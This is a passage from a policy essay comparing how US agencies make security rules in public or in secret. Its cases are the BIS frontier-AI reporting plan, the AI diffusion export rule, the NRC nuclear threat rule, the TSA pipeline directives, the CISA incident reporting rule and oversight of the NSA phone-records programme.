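BIS was not strictly required to follow the APA's section 553 procedure for the reporting plan, because the DPA exempts regulations issued under it from the APA's rulemaking sections. The DPA instead requires officials, under section 4559 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, to publish a draft, allow at least 30 days for comment and include written responses with the final regulation. In urgent cases, they can issue a temporary regulation immediately if they explain the urgency and take comments before making it permanent.

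Congress wrote these duties in 1992. Before that, officials issuing a DPA rule only had to state that they had consulted industry representatives, including trade associations, or explain why they could not. Congress thus extended consultation from industry to the general public, while the DPA remained a national defence law.

ECRA, the export-control statute, is far more permissive. Except in penalty cases, section 4821 exempts export-control functions from the APA's rulemaking sections and from sections 701 to 706, which provide for court review. In their place, the U.S. Code requires only that the president give the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its purpose.

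| | Ordinary rule under the APA | Regulation under the DPA | Regulation under ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials publish a draft? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, except for urgent temporary rules | No |
| Minimum time for comment | None in the statute | 30 days | None |
| Duty to answer comments | Significant ones | Written responses in the final regulation | None |
| Court review for arbitrariness | Yes | Yes, since the exemption leaves that chapter alone | No |
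| Advance notice to Congress | The published draft | The published draft | A private notice to two committees |

The notice to committees has some value because it gives a named forum an explanation before the decision, which most of the security programmes that worry Huysmans don't do. But the statute doesn't specify how far in advance the notice must come, and the committees can't delay a rule just by objecting to it, because they would have to persuade both chambers to pass a law.

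A company harmed by an export control can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, though the second argument rarely works. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried it after BIS put the firm on its trade blacklist, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington found that the challenge was unlikely to succeed. The company could have challenged the quality of the government's reasons if the APA had applied, but weak reasons are not enough to overturn a decision made under ECRA.

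### What BIS heard about the reporting plan

After BIS posted the comments, Bullock found that no leading AI developer opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI also asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit what the government could do with it.

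The trade groups objected more strongly to the workload. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), said its members thought this estimate was too low because the answers would need engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. It recommended annual reports. CCIA, the computer industry's association, made a similar complaint in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) and asked for 60 days to reply to follow-up questions. Both groups wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential, so even if the rule had been completed, the public would have learned who had to report but not what they reported.

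Several outsiders asked for more disclosure to the government. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued that BIS should demand raw data from safety tests because companies usually report the average result, while the rare bad result matters most for something like a biological attack. The institute also wanted to know who had done the testing and whether they had a financial interest in the outcome. It proposed that companies disclose unforeseen abilities within a week, and that BIS open a confidential channel for employees who believed their company's report was misleading. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* similarly asked for a voluntary reporting route for staff and third parties. A company under review has little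 reason to suggest these measures, which is a good argument for letting outsiders comment.

Other submissions concerned the law or particular developers. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal as an abuse of the DPA. Bullock reports that the foundation considered the DPA an emergency statute that officials should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock thought the legal objection weak, because the power to collect information is broad and Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation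 in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked for adjusted duties for open-source models.

BIS never had to respond to the comments on its proposal. Bullock had predicted that BIS would probably adopt an amended version unless a new administration changed course. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in November. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, though in September Mark and Scher still described that order as the only comprehensive federal regulation of AI capabilities. An agency has to respond to comments only when it issues a final rule, so it can abandon a proposal without replying to any commenter. This makes the procedure much less useful to people who think the government has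 done too little than to those who think it has done too much.

Some of the work also fell outside the draft rule. BIS had already sent selected companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, less than three months after President Biden signed the order, without first proposing a rule. It planned to collect the new reports under a paperwork approval it already held for defence industry surveys. It would have written the detailed questions later, since the draft allowed questions beyond the topics it listed. CCIA asked for an open consultation on the standard questionnaire. This is fairly good evidence for the scholars of routine securitization, because it shows that even an open rule can leave much of the substance to a form that officials send by email.

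### Leaving out the proposal

An agency subject to the APA can also avoid notice and comment to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, which Section 553 exempts. Mark and Scher think that licences for AI models, or secrecy rules for AI research, might well qualify. That would give the government wide room to use the exemption, because nearly any rule on frontier models has some connection to foreign rivals or weapons.

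The "good cause" exception lets an agency skip public procedure when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must explain in the rule why the exception applies, and a court may reject its reasons. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted good cause for rules that let officials revoke pilots' licences on security grounds, although the rules were issued in 2003, well over a year after the attacks of September 11. A district court ruled against the mask mandate for travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment.

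Issuing guidance is the least visible way for an agency to avoid public rulemaking. Agencies can issue interpretive rules and policy statements without first proposing them for public comment, because in theory these bind nobody. But a company that needs an agency's permission for its next product will usually follow the agency's advice. Courts can treat guidance as a rule if officials apply it as one, but only if somebody sues, and most companies would rather stay on good terms with the officials who decide on their licences.

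Agencies use these exceptions often. Mark and Scher cite a Government Accountability Office finding that agencies issued one-third of their rules without notice. The office's December 2012 report gives more precise figures. From 2003 to 2010, agencies published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules (roughly those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more) and about 44 per cent of the others. In a sample of 123 major rules issued without a proposal, agencies invited comments afterwards on 77, but never responded in 26 of those cases. The figures are old, but policy has not moved towards more consultation since. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to do so without public comment where the good cause exception applied.

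Civilian departments therefore only partly live up to the ideal of public rulemaking. They issued about one in three major rules without first publishing a draft. But a judge could ask a civilian department why it had skipped that step, which is not the case for export controls.

### The diffusion rule

BIS issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" under ECRA in January 2025. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also placed new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and capped chip exports country by country. The rule affected which countries could build large data centres, while the reporting plan would have required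 reports from at most 15 companies.

The Federal Register (2025) lists the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an "interim final rule", meaning that it took effect on January 13 and officials invited comments afterwards. According to the text reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS delayed compliance with most of the rule until May 15 because it placed global requirements on a fast-moving industry, and the delay would give companies time to study it and comment. BIS also held a public online briefing two days after the rule took effect, which it announced in the notice reproduced in FR Tracker's *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

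That was more than ECRA required. BIS had also done more than it had to in 2012, when it put proposed changes to export licence exceptions before the public, partly in response to earlier comments recorded in the Federal Register. But comments on the diffusion rule were due on May 15, the same day companies had to start complying, so officials could not have considered the last submissions before the rule took effect for those companies.

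The docket held 67 comments by the middle of May. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted parts of it tightened, including a lower limit on the computing power that buyers in middle-ranking countries could import without a licence. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the rule covered, had attacked it on the day of its release, saying the Biden administration had drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, but its complaint about the procedure was largely right.

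On May 13, two days before comments closed, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 blog essay, quotes the reason given, that the rule had "stifled American innovation". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. In July 2026 the Federal Register's entry for the rule still linked to a planned action titled "Rescinding". That plan does not repeal the rule, and until a formal notice appears, exporters have only the bureau's word that it won't enforce it.

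The APA treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, but ECRA exempted both the Biden administration's rule and the Trump administration's repeal from that process. Otherwise, BIS would have had to propose the repeal, take comments and explain why its January findings about weapons and cyberattacks no longer justified the controls, much as the car-safety agency had to explain its decision on airbags. A company or perhaps a rival could then have challenged the explanation in court. The repeal also removed the planned control category for model weights, which is one reason Commerce had to improvise when it restricted two Anthropic models by private letter in June 2026.

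The contrast between the two rules suggests that legal exemptions, rather than the technical nature of the work, keep security policy away from the public. Both rules covered technical subjects, but only one fell under a statute that required a draft. A nonprofit could therefore read the threshold in that draft, find a gap in the test data and propose a remedy a little over three months before the government changed hands. People outside government could comment on the diffusion rule only once it was finished. The comparison is imperfect because Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule in their last full week, when any administration would have been tempted to skip a draft if the statute allowed it.

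### Industry, delay and the pace of AI

Open procedures mostly attract people with money at stake. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments and also dominated informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency before it published anything.

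Some of this influence may reflect better information, since a chemical company knows its own emissions. But it is still a serious reason not to treat notice and comment as the voice of the public. At least five think tanks and advocacy groups wrote to BIS about the reporting plan, a respectable number for a rule that Bullock thought almost nobody had noticed. But CCIA also asked BIS to refine the process in "close consultation with industry", especially the companies likely to be covered, and the Chamber suggested meetings with them. Those requests resemble what the DPA required before 1992. Private meetings can still matter more than an open comment period, but the comment period leaves a public text that people can use to measure the meetings' effect.

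Mark and Scher worry mainly that rulemaking is too slow. They estimate that White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Asking ten or more companies the same questions also requires approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268 when the White House budget office's review is included. By then, they argue, a new kind of model may have made the agency's criteria obsolete. They recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from the APA, the White House reviews and the paperwork law.

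Their figures support a narrower remedy. An ordinary significant rule takes 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. White House reviews take up to 180 of those days, and public comment takes 30 to 60. The reporting plan followed a similar pattern. BIS published its draft 317 days after Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and the public had 30 days to respond. Congress could achieve most of the time savings by shortening the stages that the public never sees. For real emergencies, Congress could copy the DPA, which allows an agency to issue a temporary rule immediately and take comments before making it permanent.

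Officials still need time to read comments and to write reasons that will survive in court, and BIS had not finished in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. Technical thresholds also go out of date. BIS acknowledged in its notice that the 10^26 figure exceeded virtually all models then in use and said it would update the conditions as technology advanced. Chaudhry pointed out that better algorithms were letting developers do more with less computing power, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models. A sensible rule would keep the duty to report fixed but let officials change the threshold quickly, explaining each change. The faster procedure did not produce lasting controls either. The diffusion rule had been in force for exactly four months when the press release ended it, two days before most companies had to comply.

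### A regulator that Congress has not created

The United States has no civilian AI regulator to compare with a security agency. Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency has general authority to restrict the release of frontier models. NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. Mark and Scher think the DPA might be read to let the government require reports on large training runs, but not ban the publication of a model, because Congress meant the statute to increase the supply of critical goods. Their view is compatible with Bullock's defence of the reporting plan, which concerned only information.

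Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for agencies to base new kinds of rules on old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political significance, in that case how the country generated its electricity. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A civilian department that proposed to license frontier models today could run an exemplary comment process and still lose in court because it lacked the power to issue the rule.

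The reporting plan is limited evidence about civilian government because BIS, though a civilian bureau, was using a defence statute and only asked for information. Nobody knows how openly an American agency would behave if it had to decide whether a company could release a model while facing commercial pressure and weighing secret test results. Unless Congress passes one of the pending bills for a new regulator, the closest civilian examples are agencies that regulate particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in a medical device and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in an aircraft, but neither can stop a company from releasing the underlying general-purpose model.

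## Security rules made in public for nuclear plants, pipelines and cyber incidents

Public rulemaking on tests of dangerous AI capabilities may be possible even though the tests contain details that could help an attacker. American agencies have faced the same problem with rules on how nuclear plants repel armed raids and how pipeline companies keep out hackers, and they have published drafts of both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, is a civilian regulator with security duties. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are security agencies within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

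### The attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel

American nuclear plants must be able to defeat an attack of a defined size and kind, called the design basis threat. The first version, from 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the first attack on the World Trade Center. After September 11, 2001, it raised the standard again, but through orders that the public could not read. The April 2003 orders required more guards, more security posts and stricter checks on staff.

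Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued because the NRC had in effect revised a published rule without following the procedure for revising rules. According to Public Citizen, the case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking. In August 2005, Congress required the rulemaking by law and listed twelve factors for the commission to consider, including suicide attacks and threats from the air and water. The NRC published the draft rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), that November.

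The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), splits the standard into a public part and a restricted part. The public text lists kinds of threat, such as several groups entering at different points, attackers willing to die, help from an insider, a bomb in a boat, and a cyber attack. The specific weapons and other details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with a clearance and a need to know may read. The NRC can revise these documents as intelligence changes, without a new rulemaking, if the revisions stay within the scope of the public text.

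The public had 105 days to respond and sent 919 comments. About 820 of them asked for "beamhenges" (shields of steel beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it hit the reactor) or something similar. The NRC refused, arguing that only the armed forces could actively defend a plant against aircraft and that measures it had already ordered would limit the damage from a crash.

A few comments on narrower points had more effect. The NRC agreed with one about cyber attacks and added them to the rule. It also said its earlier orders already required plants to address cyber threats, so the change mainly made an existing duty public. Other commenters warned that the phrase "one or more teams" would let a plant prepare for only one group of attackers. The NRC recorded its disagreement but rewrote the sentence.

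Commenters could propose numbers even though the actual ones were secret. Some wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, and others for up to two dozen. The NRC disclosed its method, which included a statistical analysis of group size in hundreds of terrorist attacks, but not the result. Commenters could therefore influence the number but could not find out whether they had.

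Some commenters called this a secret rulemaking. The NRC had shown drafts of the protected documents to the industry's trade group during the comment period, and to New Jersey and Illinois, but to no citizen group. The NRC replied that these recipients had clearances and needed the information, that it had accepted no private comments, and that the documents were only guidance, which nobody could legally enforce. The claim about guidance is the least convincing. The NRC approves each plant's security plan and tests it with mock attacks, so a plant that prepared for a much weaker enemy than the guidance described would presumably fail. Industry commenters were worried too, and wanted the documents made part of the rule so that the NRC could not change the details without consulting them.

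Citizens could at least see who was responsible for the rule. The NRC's published voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), names the four commissioners who approved it and the one who disapproved in part, Jaczko.

### Evidence the judges did not see

Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the final rule because it left out attacks from the air. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). All three judges accepted that the NRC could limit the rule to attackers whom private guards could reasonably be expected to fight, and two thought it had justified leaving out aircraft. All three also rejected the argument that the NRC had improperly relied on information it kept from the public. The Atomic Energy Act specifically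 lets the commission withhold "safeguards information", and the APA leaves such provisions in force.

Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the aircraft question. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies, which found that a crash was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release dangerous radioactivity. The other studies in the record were much more worrying, including one from Argonne National Laboratory that warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The NRC had not mentioned any of them. Thomas added in a footnote that the court had to take the NRC's studies "on faith", because the commission had not offered the judges even redacted copies to read in private.

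The majority reviewed the commission's reasoning without checking the evidence that supported much of it. This was a serious and avoidable failing. Publishing the studies might have helped a terrorist, but three judges could have read them in private without that risk.

The challengers got part of what they wanted through other NRC rules. In June 2009, a month before the ruling, the NRC required new plants to be designed to survive the crash of a large airliner, though existing reactors remained exempt (Congressional Research Service, 2012). In March of that year, the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) had also turned more of the orders issued after 2001 into public regulations.

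### Pipeline directives that TSA kept renewing

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline's 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines for a week. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had given pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines and had not tracked who followed them. After the attack, TSA used an emergency power to issue binding security directives without first publishing a draft or taking public comment. The first directives required critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and adopt specific defences.

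An emergency directive can stay in force for more than 90 days only if the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The secretary of homeland security, who is TSA's superior, chairs the board. The other members are also senior executive officials, including the secretaries of defence and transportation or their delegates. The board can stop an agency that acts alone, but it is a weak check on a policy the administration supports.

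TSA kept renewing the directives. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted five directives for railways and pipelines that TSA had issued, revised and extended. TSA says it did this with industry feedback. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty since the original two, presumably because it includes new versions. According to DHS, the board ratified versions "01D" and "02E" of the two pipeline directives in the summer of 2024. The public notice of the ratification appeared in the Federal Register the following January.

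TSA published a draft of a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. It would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline operators. The higher-risk pipeline and rail operators would need a TSA-approved programme for managing cyber risk, with a yearly evaluation and a plan for detecting attacks and recovering from them. Anyone could comment until February 5, 2025, but companies had already influenced the draft. A TSA official told Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, that companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information had played a key role in deciding what they would have to submit.

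The rule was not final in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service thought that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow it. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), a machine-written summary of a January notice, indicates that pipeline companies designated as critical still had to submit cybersecurity plans for approval. TSA has published a full draft rule while governing pipelines through directives that the public had no say in. It has little reason to finish the rule quickly as long as the board keeps ratifying the directives.

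An emergency measure became ordinary administration through renewals that few people noticed, which supports Huysmans's worry about routine security practice better than anything in the nuclear case. But security work doesn't have to stall like this. The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, published a final cybersecurity rule for ships and ports in January 2025, and it took effect that July.

### A cyber reporting rule more than a year late

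Congress gave its clearest instructions for CISA's rule on cyber incidents. A law signed in March 2022 gave the agency two years to propose a rule and 18 more months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The April 2024 draft would require companies and public bodies in 16 sectors, from dams to hospitals, to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

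CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,000 organisations. Commenters objected that this was too many, that CISA would receive more reports of minor incidents than it could handle, and that the draft did too little to align with other reporting rules. The cost per organisation was small, at about $400 a year based on CISA's estimate of $1.4 billion over 11 years. By comparison, TSA's estimate of $2.14 billion over ten years averages about $730,000 a year per operator. The complaint about overlap was more reasonable, since a pipeline facility at a port could have to report to the Coast Guard, TSA and CISA under three sets of definitions and deadlines.

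The deadline for the final rule passed in October 2025. CISA had already said it would publish the rule in May 2026, and leaders of the homeland security committees had mixed reactions to the delay (Friedman, *Homeland Security lawmakers react to six-month delay of CISA mandatory incident reporting*, 2025). CISA scheduled public town halls for March and April 2026, but a lapse in the department's funding stopped them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held them in June and said it expected to finalize the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

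None of the known reasons for the delay involves secrecy. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Commenters had asked for this, so some of the delay may lead to a better rule. But until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Congress set a deadline but no penalty for missing it, and its committees could do little except complain.

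### The six questions

| Question | NRC threat rule | TSA pipeline directives | CISA incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | Five commissioners, under the Atomic Energy Act as Congress amended it in 2005 | TSA, under a general emergency power | CISA, under a 2022 law written for the task |
| What does the body publish? | Kinds of attack, replies to comments and votes, but not the numbers | Notices of ratification, and a full draft of the permanent rule | A full draft |
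| Who may comment beforehand? | Anyone, though only after the secret orders had taken effect | Industry, informally; anyone on the permanent rule | Anyone |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | Congress ordered the rule and set factors to consider | GAO reported on the first directive within about two months | Congress ordered the rule and learned of the delay beforehand |
| Who can review the decision? | A federal appeals court | A board of executive officials, and a court if somebody sues | The White House now, and courts once the rule is final |
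| What can force a change? | A lawsuit and a statute forced the rulemaking | The board can refuse to ratify | A new statute or a court order |

### A public rule with a protected annex

The nuclear rule is the closest precedent for an AI test because it keeps part of the standard itself secret. TSA and CISA published their proposed requirements in full, and the sensitive material is mostly what companies would submit, such as security plans and accounts of break-ins. An AI test would need to protect both the test tasks and the developers' unreleased results.

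Much of the NRC's design would carry over to a test like the classified one in Order 14409. A public rule could name the abilities that count, such as finding unknown software flaws or carrying out an intrusion without human help. It could also set out who decides, how quickly a developer gets an answer, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, and how to appeal. The tasks and the exact score would go in the annex. Officials could replace tasks as often as they liked within the public categories, which answers much of Mark and Scher's worry that rulemaking is too slow for AI. People without clearances could still argue about how much danger is too much, as they did about the number of attackers.

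The annex would be harder to copy for AI. Nuclear operators see the protected documents because they have to prepare for the attackers described there, and that preparation makes a plant safer. An AI developer that trained its model on the test tasks might lower the score without making the model less dangerous. The tasks would therefore probably have to stay secret from the companies too, so hardly anyone outside government could spot a bad test. Cleared experts from universities or another agency could do some of that checking.

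The public text of an AI rule would also have to be specific. The NRC's promise to keep its annex within the rule limits what the agency can put there, because "a waterborne vehicle bomb" has a fairly plain meaning. If an AI rule referred only to "advanced cyber capabilities", which could cover almost any strong model, the agency would in effect decide in the annex what the rule meant.

The NRC also acted under laws that an executive order cannot replace. One allowed it to withhold safeguards information. Others, cited in Public Citizen's *Petition for Review* (2007), let the challengers take the rule straight to an appeals court. Congress would have to pass similar laws for AI testing. It could improve on the nuclear precedent by requiring the agency to show judges, in private, any secret evidence it relies on.

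## The NSA phone-records programme as a test of intelligence oversight

Intelligence agencies rarely publish drafts of their plans. American law relies instead on a small number of overseers who may see the secrets and judge them on the public's behalf. The best-documented test of this arrangement is the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which ran under court orders from May 2006 to November 2015. After journalists revealed the programme in June 2013, the government declassified enough papers for outsiders to work out what each overseer knew and when. The same overseers matter again because the June 2026 order gave the NSA a secret test for AI models.

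### Who may see the secrets

Both chambers of Congress created intelligence committees in the 1970s, after newspapers exposed illegal spying on Americans. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the president must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. But agencies don't need the committees' approval to begin an activity. A committee that objects to a secret programme has to cut its funding or change the law, which means persuading colleagues who may know nothing about it.

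In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action (an operation abroad in which the government hides its role). They are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. George W. Bush's administration briefed a similarly small group on the surveillance it began without warrants after September 11, 2001, which included the first version of the phone-records programme. Such briefings give members almost no way to act on what they learn. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities.

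Inspectors general investigate waste and lawbreaking from inside an agency and report to its head and to Congress. The NSA's director chose the agency's inspector general until a 2014 law made the post a presidential appointment. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on requests for surveillance. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and for most of its history the court heard only the government's lawyers.

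The five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes and publish their conclusions, but they cannot issue orders. Citizens can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified records and records that another statute protects. One such statute, passed in 1959, protects almost any information about the NSA's activities, classified or not.

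### A secret reading of a public law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001 and amended in 2006, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for orders to produce "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that nearly all phone records in the country were relevant, because the NSA could find the few that mattered only by searching through the rest. Most readers of the statute would have expected it to cover something narrower, such as a suspect's hotel bills. The court accepted the government's argument in May 2006, but no judge wrote a full explanation of why the statute allowed the collection until August 2013.

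*PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014), a law blog post that reproduces the Board's summary, describes a court order that judges renewed about every ninety days. Each day, phone companies sent the NSA the numbers, time and length of calls, but not what people said. If there was reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, an analyst could use it as a "seed" and follow its contacts three steps out. In the Board's example, if every number has 75 new contacts, two steps reach 75² = 5,625 numbers, and three reach 75³ = 421,875.

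The court did respond to a serious breach. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard of reasonable suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had "so frequently and systemically violated" the privacy rules that they had never worked properly. For several months afterwards, analysts generally needed the court's permission for each search. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, because the agency faced consequences. But the judges learned of the problem only because the government reported it, more than two and a half years after their first order, and the public was not told at the time.

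### What members of Congress knew

The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings on the programme. Section 215 also had an expiry date, so Congress had to vote on it repeatedly. Before the renewals of February 2010 and May 2011, the Justice Department prepared a short classified paper that other members of Congress could read in a secure room. The Senate committee invited all senators to read it both times. The House committee did not relay the invitation to House members in 2011, when about 90 of them were new.

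Members of Congress who knew about the programme could not disclose it. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned on the Senate floor in May 2011 that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he could not tell his colleagues in open session what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly", an answer he later called clearly erroneous. Wyden had sent him the question a day in advance and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting it.

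Freedom-of-information law also failed to make the programme public. The New York Times sued in 2011 for a government report on how officials used section 215, and in May 2012 Judge William Pauley ruled that the government could keep it secret.

### From the leak to a new law

In June 2013, the Guardian published one of the court's orders to the phone company Verizon, which Edward Snowden had leaked to the newspaper. Seven weeks later, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against cutting off the programme's funding. It was the first time either chamber had openly debated whether the programme should exist.

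Legislators also turned to the Board, which had barely begun work. While the phone programme was running, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had written that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board", because the nominees were awaiting Senate confirmation and were too few for a quorum anyway. The Senate did not confirm a chairman, David Medine, until May 2013. That summer, thirteen senators asked the Board for an unclassified report so that the public and Congress could have a "long overdue debate", according to Free Government Information, a librarians' site. Pelosi (2014), in *Pelosi Statement on Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Report*, recalled that she had also written to the Board in July, as leader of the House Democrats.

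In its January 2014 report, the Board concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The majority reasoned that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that treating every record as relevant would mean the relevance requirement limited nothing. The statute let the FBI obtain records, but these went to the NSA. It also gave no basis for ordering companies to hand over records that did not yet exist. As the Board recalled in a later report, a separate privacy law bars phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include section 215 orders.

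The government replied that Congress had known of the court's interpretation when it renewed section 215, and had therefore approved it. In a passage that Techdirt (2014) quotes, the Board answered that treating the renewals this way would undermine the public's ability "to know what the law is" and to hold its representatives accountable for their choices. This is the most important argument in the report. If a vote on a public text also approves a secret meaning, secrecy keeps voters out of the debate and also makes their representatives look as if they had agreed to that meaning.

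The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, it found one case in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. A federal appeals court later read the classified evidence in his case and ruled that officials' public statements about the programme's value there did not match it. The cleared overseers could have asked in any year since 2006 whether the programme worked, and could have acted on the answer without disclosing classified information.

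The report did not stop the programme. President Barack Obama had already limited searches to two steps and asked for a judge to approve each seed number. The surveillance court kept renewing the orders at his administration's request. Medine presented the findings to the House Judiciary Committee within two weeks (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held its own hearing the following week.

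An ordinary court could now hear a challenge as well. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a suit over a different surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that anyone had monitored them. The leaked order gave that proof to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer. Judge Pauley, who had kept the earlier report secret, dismissed the ACLU's suit in December 2013. On appeal, the government argued that Congress had never meant customers to sue over section 215. The appeals court disagreed, allowed the claim under the APA, and held on May 7, 2015 that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized", as quoted by the American Society of International Law. It did not decide the constitutional questions.

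The Second Circuit did not order the NSA to stop, because section 215 would expire on June 1 anyway, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. The ruling mattered mainly because members of Congress could no longer vote to renew section 215 without taking a position on bulk collection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, a renewal without changes might now count as Congress's approval of the programme, since it was now public knowledge.

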